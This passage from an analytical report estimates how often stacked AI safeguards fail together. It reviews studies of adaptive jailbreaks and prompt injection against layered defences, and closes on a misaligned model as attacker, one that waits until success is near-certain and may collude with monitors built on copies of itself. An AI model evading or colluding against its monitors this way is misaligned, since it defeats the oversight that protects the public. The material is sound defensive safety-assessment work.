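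This gives the worst-case rule a firmer basis than caution alone, at least for people who accept the axioms. But an assessor who excludes no prior can never learn from clean tests. If a prior puts all its probability on a 5% joint failure rate, Bayes' theorem leaves it there even after a million demands without a failure. The assessor therefore needs a rule for dropping the most pessimistic priors if evidence is to overturn the worst-case default. A confidence limit provides one by discarding failure rates that would have made the test result very unlikely. Fixing the learning parameter s also works, because evidence can then change every prior in the set.

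### Priors chosen to suit the claim

All these methods, except the unrestricted worst case, are open to the objection that whoever chooses the prior can choose the answer. Suppose the joint failure probability must not exceed 0.5%. With a 10% doubt about independence, the stack in the running example averages 0.59%, which is over the limit. If the developer lowers the doubt to 8%, the average falls to 0.49% and the stack passes. It is hard to imagine evidence about the design of a filter, a classifier and a review process that would justify 8% but not 10%.

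Littlewood and Povyakalo encountered a version of this problem in the licensing of a protection system with two software channels, either of which could act alone. To meet a target of one failure in a million demands, the engineers claimed failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100 for the channels and multiplied them. They argued that these rates were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that this offsets pessimism about the channels' failure rates against optimism about their independence without measuring either.

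They proposed running the calculation backwards. The regulator takes the developer's claim, the single failure rates and the number of clean tests, and works out the largest doubt about independence that the claim can tolerate. For the stack in the running example, their formula gives:

| Clean demands | Largest doubt if the claim is 0.5% | Largest doubt if the claim is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% |
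| 100 | 62% | 23% |
| 300 | 92% | 53% |

A developer who claims 0.2% without testing the whole stack is asking the regulator to be 98% sure that the safeguards fail together no more often than independent ones would. Few regulators would agree to that for three safeguards that look for the same signs of danger. Littlewood and Povyakalo call this use of their method "policing", and think it more plausible than asking assessors to state how much doubt they have and defend it.

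A regulator still needs some idea of how much doubt is reasonable. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest taking earlier systems that regulators accepted and that then performed well, calculating the largest tolerable doubt for each, and using the smallest of these figures for a new system. AI safeguards have no such history. The only figure Littlewood and Povyakalo could find for software came from the Knight–Leveson experiment, where 23 of 162 pairs of programs (14%) failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This figure may be too low, because a test can easily miss dependence between programs that rarely fail.

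Littlewood, Popov and Strigini regard reliance on priors as the main difficulty of Bayesian methods but also their main advantage, because assessors have to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. Stating them is a fair answer to the charge that priors conceal a convenient choice, but it does not make the choice better founded. Joint testing can make the choice of prior matter less. Without tests, the stack meets the 0.5% limit at 8% doubt but not at 10%. After 100 clean and representative demands, it meets the limit at any doubt up to 62%.

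## How often AI safeguards have been found to fail together

Few researchers have tested AI safeguards together. Yang tested safeguards on AI agents, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested safeguards against harmful requests to chatbots. More researchers have counted the mistakes that language models share, which is relevant because many filters, classifiers and monitors are language models themselves.

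The results are easier to compare if each measured rate is placed between independence and the worst case:

overlap = (measured joint rate − product of single rates) / (smallest single rate − product of single rates)

The overlap is 0% if the safeguards fail independently and 100% under worst-case dependence. If the filter and the classifier in the running example failed together on 2% of requests, their overlap would be (2 − 0.5)/(5 − 0.5), or 33%. For two safeguards, the overlap equals their correlation divided by the highest correlation their failure rates allow.

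### Rules and language-model judges

Yang tested safeguards that check an AI agent's next action, such as running a command, before it happens. The safeguards were a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search the action's text for known patterns, and four language models acting as judges. Each safeguard gave a verdict on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labelled as ones to block.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. Both would have missed 1.1% of the actions if they had failed independently, and 10.5% in the worst case, where they missed exactly the same ones. Both actually missed 5.2% (29 actions), which is 43% of the way from independence to the worst case. Every other pair of judges was closer to the worst case. The median for the six pairs was 70%, and in the most extreme pair one judge missed 49 of the 59 actions that the other missed.

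Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Only seven actions got past both, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, but even at the top of that interval the overlap would be only about 13%. Yang also tested for independence using a threshold set in advance, and none of the four pairs of rules and judge passed. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if the safeguards had been perfectly independent.

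These figures depend on what counts as a miss. A safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. The figures above count a review as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone is there to review the action. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to review, so its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8% when reviews count as misses. The median overlap between judges then falls to 50%, while the rules and the judges remain close to independent. Yang reports that the choice of definition reversed five conclusions, and that counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that sent the most actions to review.

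With reviews counted as misses, all four judges missed the same 19 actions, or 3.4%. Multiplying their miss rates predicts 0.03% if they fail independently. The best judge alone missed 9.8%. The rules stopped 17 of those 19 actions, which is strong evidence that adding a different kind of safeguard can help more than adding another of the same kind.

However, the rules had some advantages in this test. The same project built both the rules and the three collections of actions used to test them. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added to them after seeing failures in another. On the third, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Even if two safeguards are independent, one that misses half of all dangerous actions will also miss about half of those the other misses.

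Improving the rules did not necessarily improve the stack either. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules stopped none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges. A developer who reported only the lower miss rate would have wrongly implied that the stack had improved.

Yang's less favourable third-party result came from RedCode, a collection of risky computer commands. When the rules were paired with a judge, their joint failures on these commands were about halfway between independence and the worst case. Of the 558 commands that all three judges assessed, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Much of the overlap between rules and judges came from commands that were difficult for every safeguard. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards in any of these tests.

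### Three ways to measure joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, using 100 harmful behaviours and automated attacks. The safeguards included text filters, a classifier, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one:

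- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful behaviours get past each safeguard when testers attack the safeguards separately, with different wording for each.
- Prompt-level co-failure is how often two safeguards fail on exactly the same input.
- The assembled-stack residual is how often attacks on the complete stack succeed.

Suppose attackers can get a request for help with the same crime past either a filter or a classifier, but every wording that gets past one is stopped by the other. Their behaviour-level overlap is then complete, even though they never fail on the same prompt. The joint failure probability in the Fréchet limits therefore corresponds only to prompt-level co-failure. Measuring what happens when someone attacks the whole system requires the assembled-stack residual, since neither of the other measures captures this.

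At the behaviour level, the correlations between safeguards on Vicuna were high, but not clearly higher than those between repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards, leaving out the classifier, which blocked nearly everything. Without safeguards, the average correlation between two runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, well within the variation between runs.

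The safeguards were still far from independent. Some behaviours were easier than others to elicit from the model, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of uneven difficulty. The test therefore could not show that the shared failures came from a weakness in any particular pair, but a stack still fails when a request is hard for every safeguard in it. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between runs, too much for a useful comparison.

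To measure failures at the prompt level, the researchers ran 800 prompts from their attacks on Vicuna through every safeguard. Two safeguards blocked none of them, so their failures overlapped completely. This overlap is little evidence of whether they share a design flaw, since neither had any effect on these inputs. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to almost every prompt, while the classifier blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such a test to show which safeguards have any effect.

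The results for complete stacks are the most relevant to a safety case. Without the classifier, the best of the remaining six safeguards on Vicuna let through 65% of attacks. Multiplying the six failure rates gives about 14%. A more careful estimate, counting only the behaviours on which all six had failed in separate tests, gives 47%. When the researchers attacked all six together, 57% of attempts succeeded, an overlap of about 85%. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and the estimate from separate tests was below the measured rate each time.

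On Llama 2, the same six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with an estimate of 1.3% from separate tests. The best safeguard alone let through 5.3%, a difference of only three attacks in 300 that could easily be chance. A stack cannot fail more often than its best safeguard if the inputs are the same and each safeguard behaves as it did alone. In these tests, however, the inputs differed, and some safeguards changed the prompt or answer that others then checked. Worst-case crediting, which uses the smallest failure rate from separate tests, therefore does not give a guaranteed upper limit for the assembled stack.

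Separate tests also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests. With all seven safeguards on Vicuna, the estimated rate was 60% and the measured rate was 83%.

The two models are small and old, and most of the safeguards were weak against these attacks. On Vicuna, the stack that included the classifier let through about 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the classifier alone. Too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the other six safeguards helped. The study is stronger evidence that developers should test the assembled stack than evidence of how much current safeguards overlap.

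### Shared errors across language models

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. The study covered 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, drawn from 15 open models and five datasets. Based on their text answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. The average overlap was 34%.

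The researchers then replaced the text answers with probes, which read a model's internal activity. This lowered the joint failure rate to about 9%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those of the text answers, with an overlap of 36% for one type of probe and 48% for another.

Choosing models from different families made little difference. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the other type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so models from different families failed together slightly more often. Yang similarly found that a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges by 42% to 68%. Ghanem suggests this is because vendors typically train their models on much of the same public data.

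Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they are both wrong about the false one. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Using this check, one could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It could reveal shared errors in everyday use, but it cannot show that they are rare, so a developer could not use it to justify departing from the worst-case default.

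*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The most accurate model was wrong on 28.2% of the questions. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

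In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 15 models were all wrong on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions, while the best model was wrong on 7.7%. In a larger test, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model fails, which pairwise correlations cannot represent. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. Either way, the result illustrates the earlier warning that testing safeguards in pairs can understate how often a larger stack fails.

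*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a set of legal questions. All 15 were wrong at once on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. But when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern among more than 350 older models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This suggests overlap may not shrink as models improve.

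How often two models agree when both are wrong does not measure how often they fail together. Such agreement matters most for safeguards that compare two models' answers and raise an alarm if they differ. Correlation between forecasting errors does not measure how often models fail together either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three vendors over 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

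### Failure modes of alignment techniques

Most of these measurements concern safeguards or judges that check a request, an answer or an action. Developers also rely on alignment techniques, which are meant to make the model itself behave safely, and nobody can yet measure how often those would fail together in a highly capable system. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that pretend to be aligned, and used conceptual analysis to judge which of seven techniques each condition would affect.

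Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations, share only that clear weakness. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining these two.

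They describe the analysis as highly exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, they list deception and collusion in their table as conditions that iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems to learn, can withstand, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques could also both be vulnerable to deception and still fail in different cases, so a shared weakness doesn't determine how often they fail together. The analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for deciding how much credit to give them.

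### The measurements against each default

The table covers the tests for which both limits are known or easy to estimate. The row for four judges counts reviews as misses.

| What the researchers tested | Source | Independence | Measured | Worst case | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | Yang | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.5% | About 0% |
| Two judges | Yang | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 43% |
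| Four judges | Yang | 0.03% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 34% |
| Six safeguards on Vicuna | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 14% | 57% | 65% | 85% |
| Nine models, sentence pairs | Kohli | Under 0.01% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 18% |
| 15 models, mixed questions | Chen | Near 0% | 3.3% | 7.7% | 43% |
| 15 models, legal questions | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Near 0% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 17% |

Assuming independence is a poor default for safeguards that are all language models. The assumption understates joint failure about fivefold for Yang's two judges and, because the error compounds with each added judge, more than a hundredfold for all four. It was accurate for rules paired with a judge, but only on the collections that came from the same project as the rules.

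Assuming the worst case overstated joint failure in every row, though often by less than assuming independence understated it. The overstatement was a factor of two for the two judges, three for the four judges and about eight for the rules and a judge. If the filter and the classifier in the running example overlapped as much as Yang's pairs of judges did, they would fail together on roughly 2.4% to 4.1% of requests. Assuming the worst case would overstate that rate about twofold at most, while assuming independence would understate it about fivefold at least. None of these researchers tested a human reviewer alongside AI safeguards, so there is no comparable figure for the third safeguard.

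A common-cause factor could match these results, but not with values borrowed from engineering. Fitting the beta-factor model to Yang's six pairs of judges gives a β between about 0.45 and 0.85, depending on the pair and the definition of a miss. Even the lowest value is more than four times the highest in the IEC 61508-6 table. For most pairs that combine rules with a judge, the fitted β is close to zero. A regulator using this model would therefore do better to set different values for different kinds of safeguard than one value for every stack, although a single study is weak evidence for any particular number.

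The measurements also conflict with some of the simpler priors. A prior that allows only independence or the worst case excludes the middle of the range, where most pairs of language models fall. The prior centred on a β of 0.1 puts almost no weight on values as high as those fitted to the pairs of judges. All six of Yang's pairs of judges failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. An assessor who applies Littlewood and Povyakalo's method to two language-model judges should therefore set the initial doubt about independence close to 100%, far above the 14% from the Knight–Leveson experiment.

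## Whether an attacker brings about the worst case

Except for Alotaibi and Ahmed, these researchers used fixed collections of requests, actions and questions that nobody had adapted to get past a safeguard. Someone who wants help with a weapon will adapt. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary may be able to get through every layer below a certain strength, so one very secure layer could be worth more than several ordinary ones. Set out in full, the argument runs:

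1. Attackers choose their inputs, so it doesn't matter how rarely an input turns up in ordinary use.
2. They can learn how the whole stack responds and adjust what they send.
3. Some input that defeats the best safeguard also defeats all the others.
4. Attackers can find that input.
5. The joint failure probability therefore rises to the failure probability of the best safeguard.

### How far the premises hold

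Attackers choose their inputs, so a safeguard's failure rate depends on what they send. In the earlier example of easy and hard demands, an attacker who sends only hard ones gets past each safeguard 41% of the time and past both 16.8% of the time, more than three times the supposed worst case of 5%. The two safeguards fail independently on these demands, which are all equally hard, so the increase comes entirely from each safeguard's higher failure rate.

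Persistence seems to matter more than learning from the stack's responses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence that adds protective instructions to every request and then checks every answer. Fixed prompts beat it on 9.7% of harmful behaviours with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. An automated attacker with ten attempts at each behaviour beat it on 45.0% and 11.7%, respectively.

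The researchers then tested the Qwen model on a sample of 100 behaviours with the replies hidden from the attacker. The attacker still beat the defence on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 for the fixed prompts. The difference between 41 and 48 could easily be chance. A small test in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) had a similar result. The defence stopped 87% of attacks from someone who saw only its outputs and 87% from someone with a reconstructed copy of it, compared with 94% of fixed attacks. Samples this small could miss a real advantage from having more information, but the results suggest that a developer gains little by making refusals less informative.

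The argument depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness, which they can do even if they fail independently. In the running example, independent safeguards still let one harmful request in 1,000 past all three, and an attacker needs to find only one such request. Yang's rules and judge were close to independent, but Yang warns developers not to treat this as protection against an attack aimed at the few actions that both miss.

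Near-independence does make an attacker's search longer. Someone who draws requests at random from the test collection needs 1,000 tries on average to beat the stack if the safeguards are independent, and 20 under worst-case dependence. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe a similar trade-off for the 13 root name servers that the internet relied on, any one of which could keep the service going. Attacking every server's building, or guessing a separate password for each server, takes close to 13 times the effort of doing so for one. If the servers share a software defect, an attacker who has defeated one can defeat the other 12 with hardly any extra effort.

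The cost of finding a shared weakness varies widely between AI developers. The research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, and *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that they can also defeat complete stacks of defences, including some stacks that fixed attacks had rarely or never beaten.

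A stack of safeguards that holds in a test may still fail against a more inventive attacker. Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. If those attempts were a random sample of all future ones, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.05%. That limit does not apply to a more sophisticated attacker, whose attempts the sample does not represent.

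If all the premises hold, the conclusion understates the risk. Once an attacker has an input that defeats every safeguard, sending it again will usually work. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. The joint failure probability then equals that of the best safeguard on the attacker's chosen input, which may be close to 100%, so the 5% from the test collection doesn't apply.

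### The bound under attack

Worst-case crediting can survive this, provided that the assessor uses the right failure rates. Let Q be the mix of inputs that an attacker sends, and let aᵢ be the highest success rate that any permitted attack reaches against safeguard i alone. "Permitted" covers whatever limits the assessor sets on the attacker's money, skill, access and number of attempts. Then

Q(all fail) ≤ minᵢ Q(safeguard i fails) ≤ minᵢ aᵢ

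The left inequality is the Fréchet upper limit again, applied to the attacker's inputs instead of a test collection. The right inequality holds because Q is a permitted attack, so it cannot beat any safeguard more often than the most successful permitted attack on that safeguard.

The limit therefore holds against attackers only if the tester measured each safeguard's failure rate under attacks at least as strong as the real ones. If the filter misses 5% of requests in a benchmark but 60% under adaptive attack, the 5% figure does not limit how often all the safeguards fail together under that attack. If the same kind of attack beats the classifier 30% of the time and the reviewer 40%, the worst-case joint failure probability is 30%, because the classifier is now the best safeguard instead of the filter.

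Changes of this kind happen in practice. On the Llama model, Bayoumi and colleagues compared a reminder of the model's safety obligations with a method that marks the user's text as data. Fixed prompts beat the reminder on 8.0% of behaviours and the marking on 7.0%. With ten attempts, the attacker beat the reminder on 16.3% and the marking on 31.3%. A developer with only the fixed-prompt results would have chosen the marking, which the attacker beat almost twice as often. Even the guard classifier that dominated Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through 3% of one family of attacks and 19% of another.

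Attack tests also err on the low side. The limit requires a rate that no permitted attack exceeds, but a test shows only that some attack has reached a certain rate. Bayoumi and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because a determined attacker would not stop at ten attempts. An assessor could defend a claim about amateurs who have ten attempts and $300 much more easily than a claim about all attackers. For a few safeguards, such as a server-side cap on refunds, a developer may be able to prove that no input gets through. For a classifier facing an unrestricted attacker, the assessor may have to set aᵢ close to 100%.

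The bound also requires each safeguard to behave in the stack as it did when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards did not, since together they refused more harmless prompts than separate tests had suggested. Interactions could also make a stack laxer. A safeguard that rewords requests might remove the terms that a later filter looks for, and a human reviewer who knows that two automated checks have passed a request may read it less carefully.

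A tester can avoid this problem by attacking each safeguard within the full stack. The other safeguards run as usual and may change the request or the answer, but they do not block anything. Every joint failure of the real stack then also counts as a failure of the safeguard under test, so the bound holds again.

### When no single input defeats every safeguard

An attacker can also succeed far less often than the worst-case limit allows. Suppose that safeguard A misses every request with a cover story and no others, while safeguard B misses every request with unusual wording and no others. An attacker facing either one alone succeeds every time, so both values of aᵢ are 100% and so is the worst-case limit. But if no request can have both features, no request can get past the stack.

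Testing by type of attack reveals this kind of protection. Write aᵢ(t) for the highest success rate against safeguard i within attack type t. Whatever mix of types the attacker chooses, the joint failure probability cannot exceed

maxₜ minᵢ aᵢ(t)

For each type, the assessor takes the safeguard that copes best with it, and then looks for the type where even that safeguard does worst. This figure is never higher than minᵢ aᵢ and can be far lower. The earlier example of safeguards that differ on purpose shows the gap, if every request within a type is equally likely to get through:

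| Type of request | A fails | B fails | Limit on both failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 41% | 1% | 1% |
| Unusual wording | 1% | 41% | 1% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker can beat each safeguard alone 41% of the time, so the two can fail together at most 41% of the time. Calculating this bound separately for each type of request lowers it to 1%, without assuming anything about how failures overlap within a type. But if attackers can combine a cover story with unusual wording, and each safeguard fails on 41% of such requests, the bound returns to 41%. An attacker can send only these requests, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic.

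Littlewood and Strigini published the version of this limit for a known mix of attacks and illustrated it with network intrusion detectors. They multiply each attack type's share by the lower of the two failure rates for that type, then add the results. With the original shares in the example, this also gives 1%, compared with 5% from the overall failure rates. They also point out that attackers control the mix, which is a reason to use the worst type instead of the average. Most of the tests they reviewed gave only one average rate for each detector, which is not enough for either calculation.

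The method works only if the types cover everything an attacker might send. A new kind of request belongs to none of the tested types, so its failure rates could be anything. A developer who relies on incompatible weaknesses therefore has to explain why no input could exploit both. Ideally, the explanation is based on how the safeguards work and not just on a failure to find such an input.

Evidence on real safeguards is mixed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, no pair let through fewer attacks than its better member did alone. In the closest case, 72.3% of attacks got past the pair and 72.0% got past the better member. Worst-case crediting was therefore about right for these pairs, but most of them included a safeguard that had almost no effect on the attacks, so they are weak evidence about pairs of stronger safeguards. In the test by Bayoumi and colleagues,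 the check on answers helped even though attackers could also beat it. With fixed prompts on the Qwen model, it cut the attack success rate from 18.3% to 9.7%.

Successful attacks can also be specific to one system. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed each one once against the Llama model behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. This test compared two models rather than two safeguards in one stack, and the Llama model was harder to beat anyway. Still, an input that defeats one system need not defeat another, so a shared weakness is something to test for in each stack.

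### Repeated attempts

A joint failure probability is the chance that all the safeguards fail on a single attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts | Success if safeguards are independent | Success under worst-case dependence |
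|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The choice of default matters most when attackers have few attempts. A developer who reliably cuts people off after ten suspicious requests has good reason to find out whether the chance of a breach is 1% or 40%. If an attacker can make several thousand attempts, the stack will probably fail under either assumption. OscarD grants that even a weak layer can delay attackers or raise an alarm. This can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, a benefit that a joint failure probability for single requests doesn't measure.

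Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula. If query j has probability pⱼ of producing the harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They found that many queries that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of working. A test of a few hundred queries can therefore find no failures, even though some will appear when the public sends millions. Their method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases involving misuse. They assumed that attackers do not adapt, so the forecasts account for repeated attempts but not for new methods of attack.

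Real attempts are far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. A shortfall like this would be expected if some tasks were easy for the attacker and others almost hopeless, because repeating a hopeless attack adds little. When the chance of success varies across tasks in this way, applying the formula for independent attempts to the average success rate always overstates how often an attacker will succeed by repeating attempts without improving. An attacker who improves between attempts could exceed the formula's figure.

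Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, flatten in the same way. VentureBeat reports that in a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries, but the attackers needed 200. With safeguards, they reached 57.1% after 200 attempts. The safeguards therefore still helped against persistent attackers, but reporting only single attempts would have given a very incomplete picture.

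The worst-case bound also applies to a series of attempts. If a stack fails at least once in 100 attempts, each safeguard has failed at least once, so the stack cannot be easier to beat within 100 attempts than its best safeguard. For this bound to hold, the test of the single safeguard must allow as many attempts and give the attacker as much information as the real stack would. The bound can be very loose, because an attacker might beat the filter on the third attempt and the classifier on the seventieth without ever beating both at once. This is the gap between Alotaibi and Ahmed's measures for behaviours and for prompts.

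### Whether probabilities suit an intelligent adversary

Some security specialists reject failure probabilities because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini compare this with an older claim that software failures are "systematic" and so could not be described by probabilities. They think people who make either claim confuse how a failure happens with what an observer can predict. A program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Similarly, a system's owner doesn't know when someone will next break in, even though the intruder acts deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini treat the probability of a one-off event as a strength of belief, and they accept that there will be almost no data to support such a belief about attacks by hostile governments.

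In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with 28 biological agents, using experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make each choice. A National Academies committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised against using it. Because terrorists observe defences and adjust to them, the committee wanted the probability of their choices to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It still concluded that probability theory suited the task and that no alternative was needed.

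The department's defenders continued to rank risks by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm it does (consequence). Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, partly because it ignores correlations between its factors that can reverse the ranking. Attackers create such a correlation by preferring targets where they expect to succeed. Multiplying safeguards' failure rates has a similar flaw if attackers prefer inputs that several safeguards miss.

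Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed how attackers can make a defender's estimate false by responding to it. If they read the defender's ranking of attacks and avoid those listed as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. If they instead choose the attack that the defender rates most likely to succeed, almost any ranking will seem correct. A published safety case could have either effect, because attackers could learn from it which safeguard the developer considers weakest.

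Attackers may also know more than the defender. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. An attacker who has to choose without further information does better with B, and protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, protecting against both saves more lives, 576,000 on average. People who can test prompts privately on a similar open model are in much the same position as the attacker who can check beforehand.

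Past data can mislead for the same reason. In another invented example, both elite and ordinary attackers succeeded about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. But elite attackers had made most of the type A attacks, so 46% of all type A attacks had succeeded and only 11% of type B. A defender who saw only these totals would strengthen the protection against A. A developer's logs could mislead in the same way if the most skilled users all attack one safeguard and leave another alone.

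Barry Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox recommend applying a form of the maxmin rule to the range of probabilities the attacker might plausibly act on.

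The critics' case is strong against a fixed probability that an attack will occur or take a certain form. It is weaker against a failure rate defined for specified attacks, such as "at most 2% within ten attempts by a skilled tester with full access". That figure is not a prediction about who will attack. It remains useful if attackers change their plans but stay within the specified limits, and a reader can see when they have exceeded them. A beta factor or a prior fitted to ordinary requests has neither advantage.

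### A misaligned model as the attacker

OscarD names a superhuman AI as one possible adversary. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would differ from a human attacker in several ways. It might know the code of its monitors, and if a single failed attempt would expose it, it might wait until it was almost certain to succeed. Brown and Cox describe human attackers who are similarly patient, striking rarely but succeeding more often when they do. If a model waited like this, a low rate of incidents would be poor evidence that the safeguards work. A monitor built on a copy of the model might also cooperate with it, and so behave differently in the stack than it did alone. Tests on weaker models cannot establish the highest success rate a stronger one could reach. Until developers have better evidence, an assessor would probably have to assume that a monitor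 built on a copy gives no protection against this threat, and rely on barriers that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as restrictions on network access.

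## Whether worst-case crediting discourages added safeguards

Under worst-case crediting, a developer gets no credit for adding a safeguard weaker than its best one, even if the added safeguard stops harmful requests that the others miss. Critics can argue that developers will therefore build fewer safeguards, leaving the public less safe.

### A fourth safeguard and an exact copy

Suppose the developer in the running example considers adding a monitor that reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest request. The monitor fails on 30% of harmful requests. The table shows the joint failure probability the developer could claim as it adds safeguards. In the last row, a second copy of the filter replaces the monitor.

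| Stack | Independence | Common-cause model, β = 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Filter and classifier | 0.5% | 0.93% | 5% |
| Filter, classifier and reviewer | 0.1% | 0.58% | 5% |
| The same three and the monitor | 0.03% | 0.52% | 5% |
| The same three and a copy of the filter | 0.005% | 0.50% | 5% |

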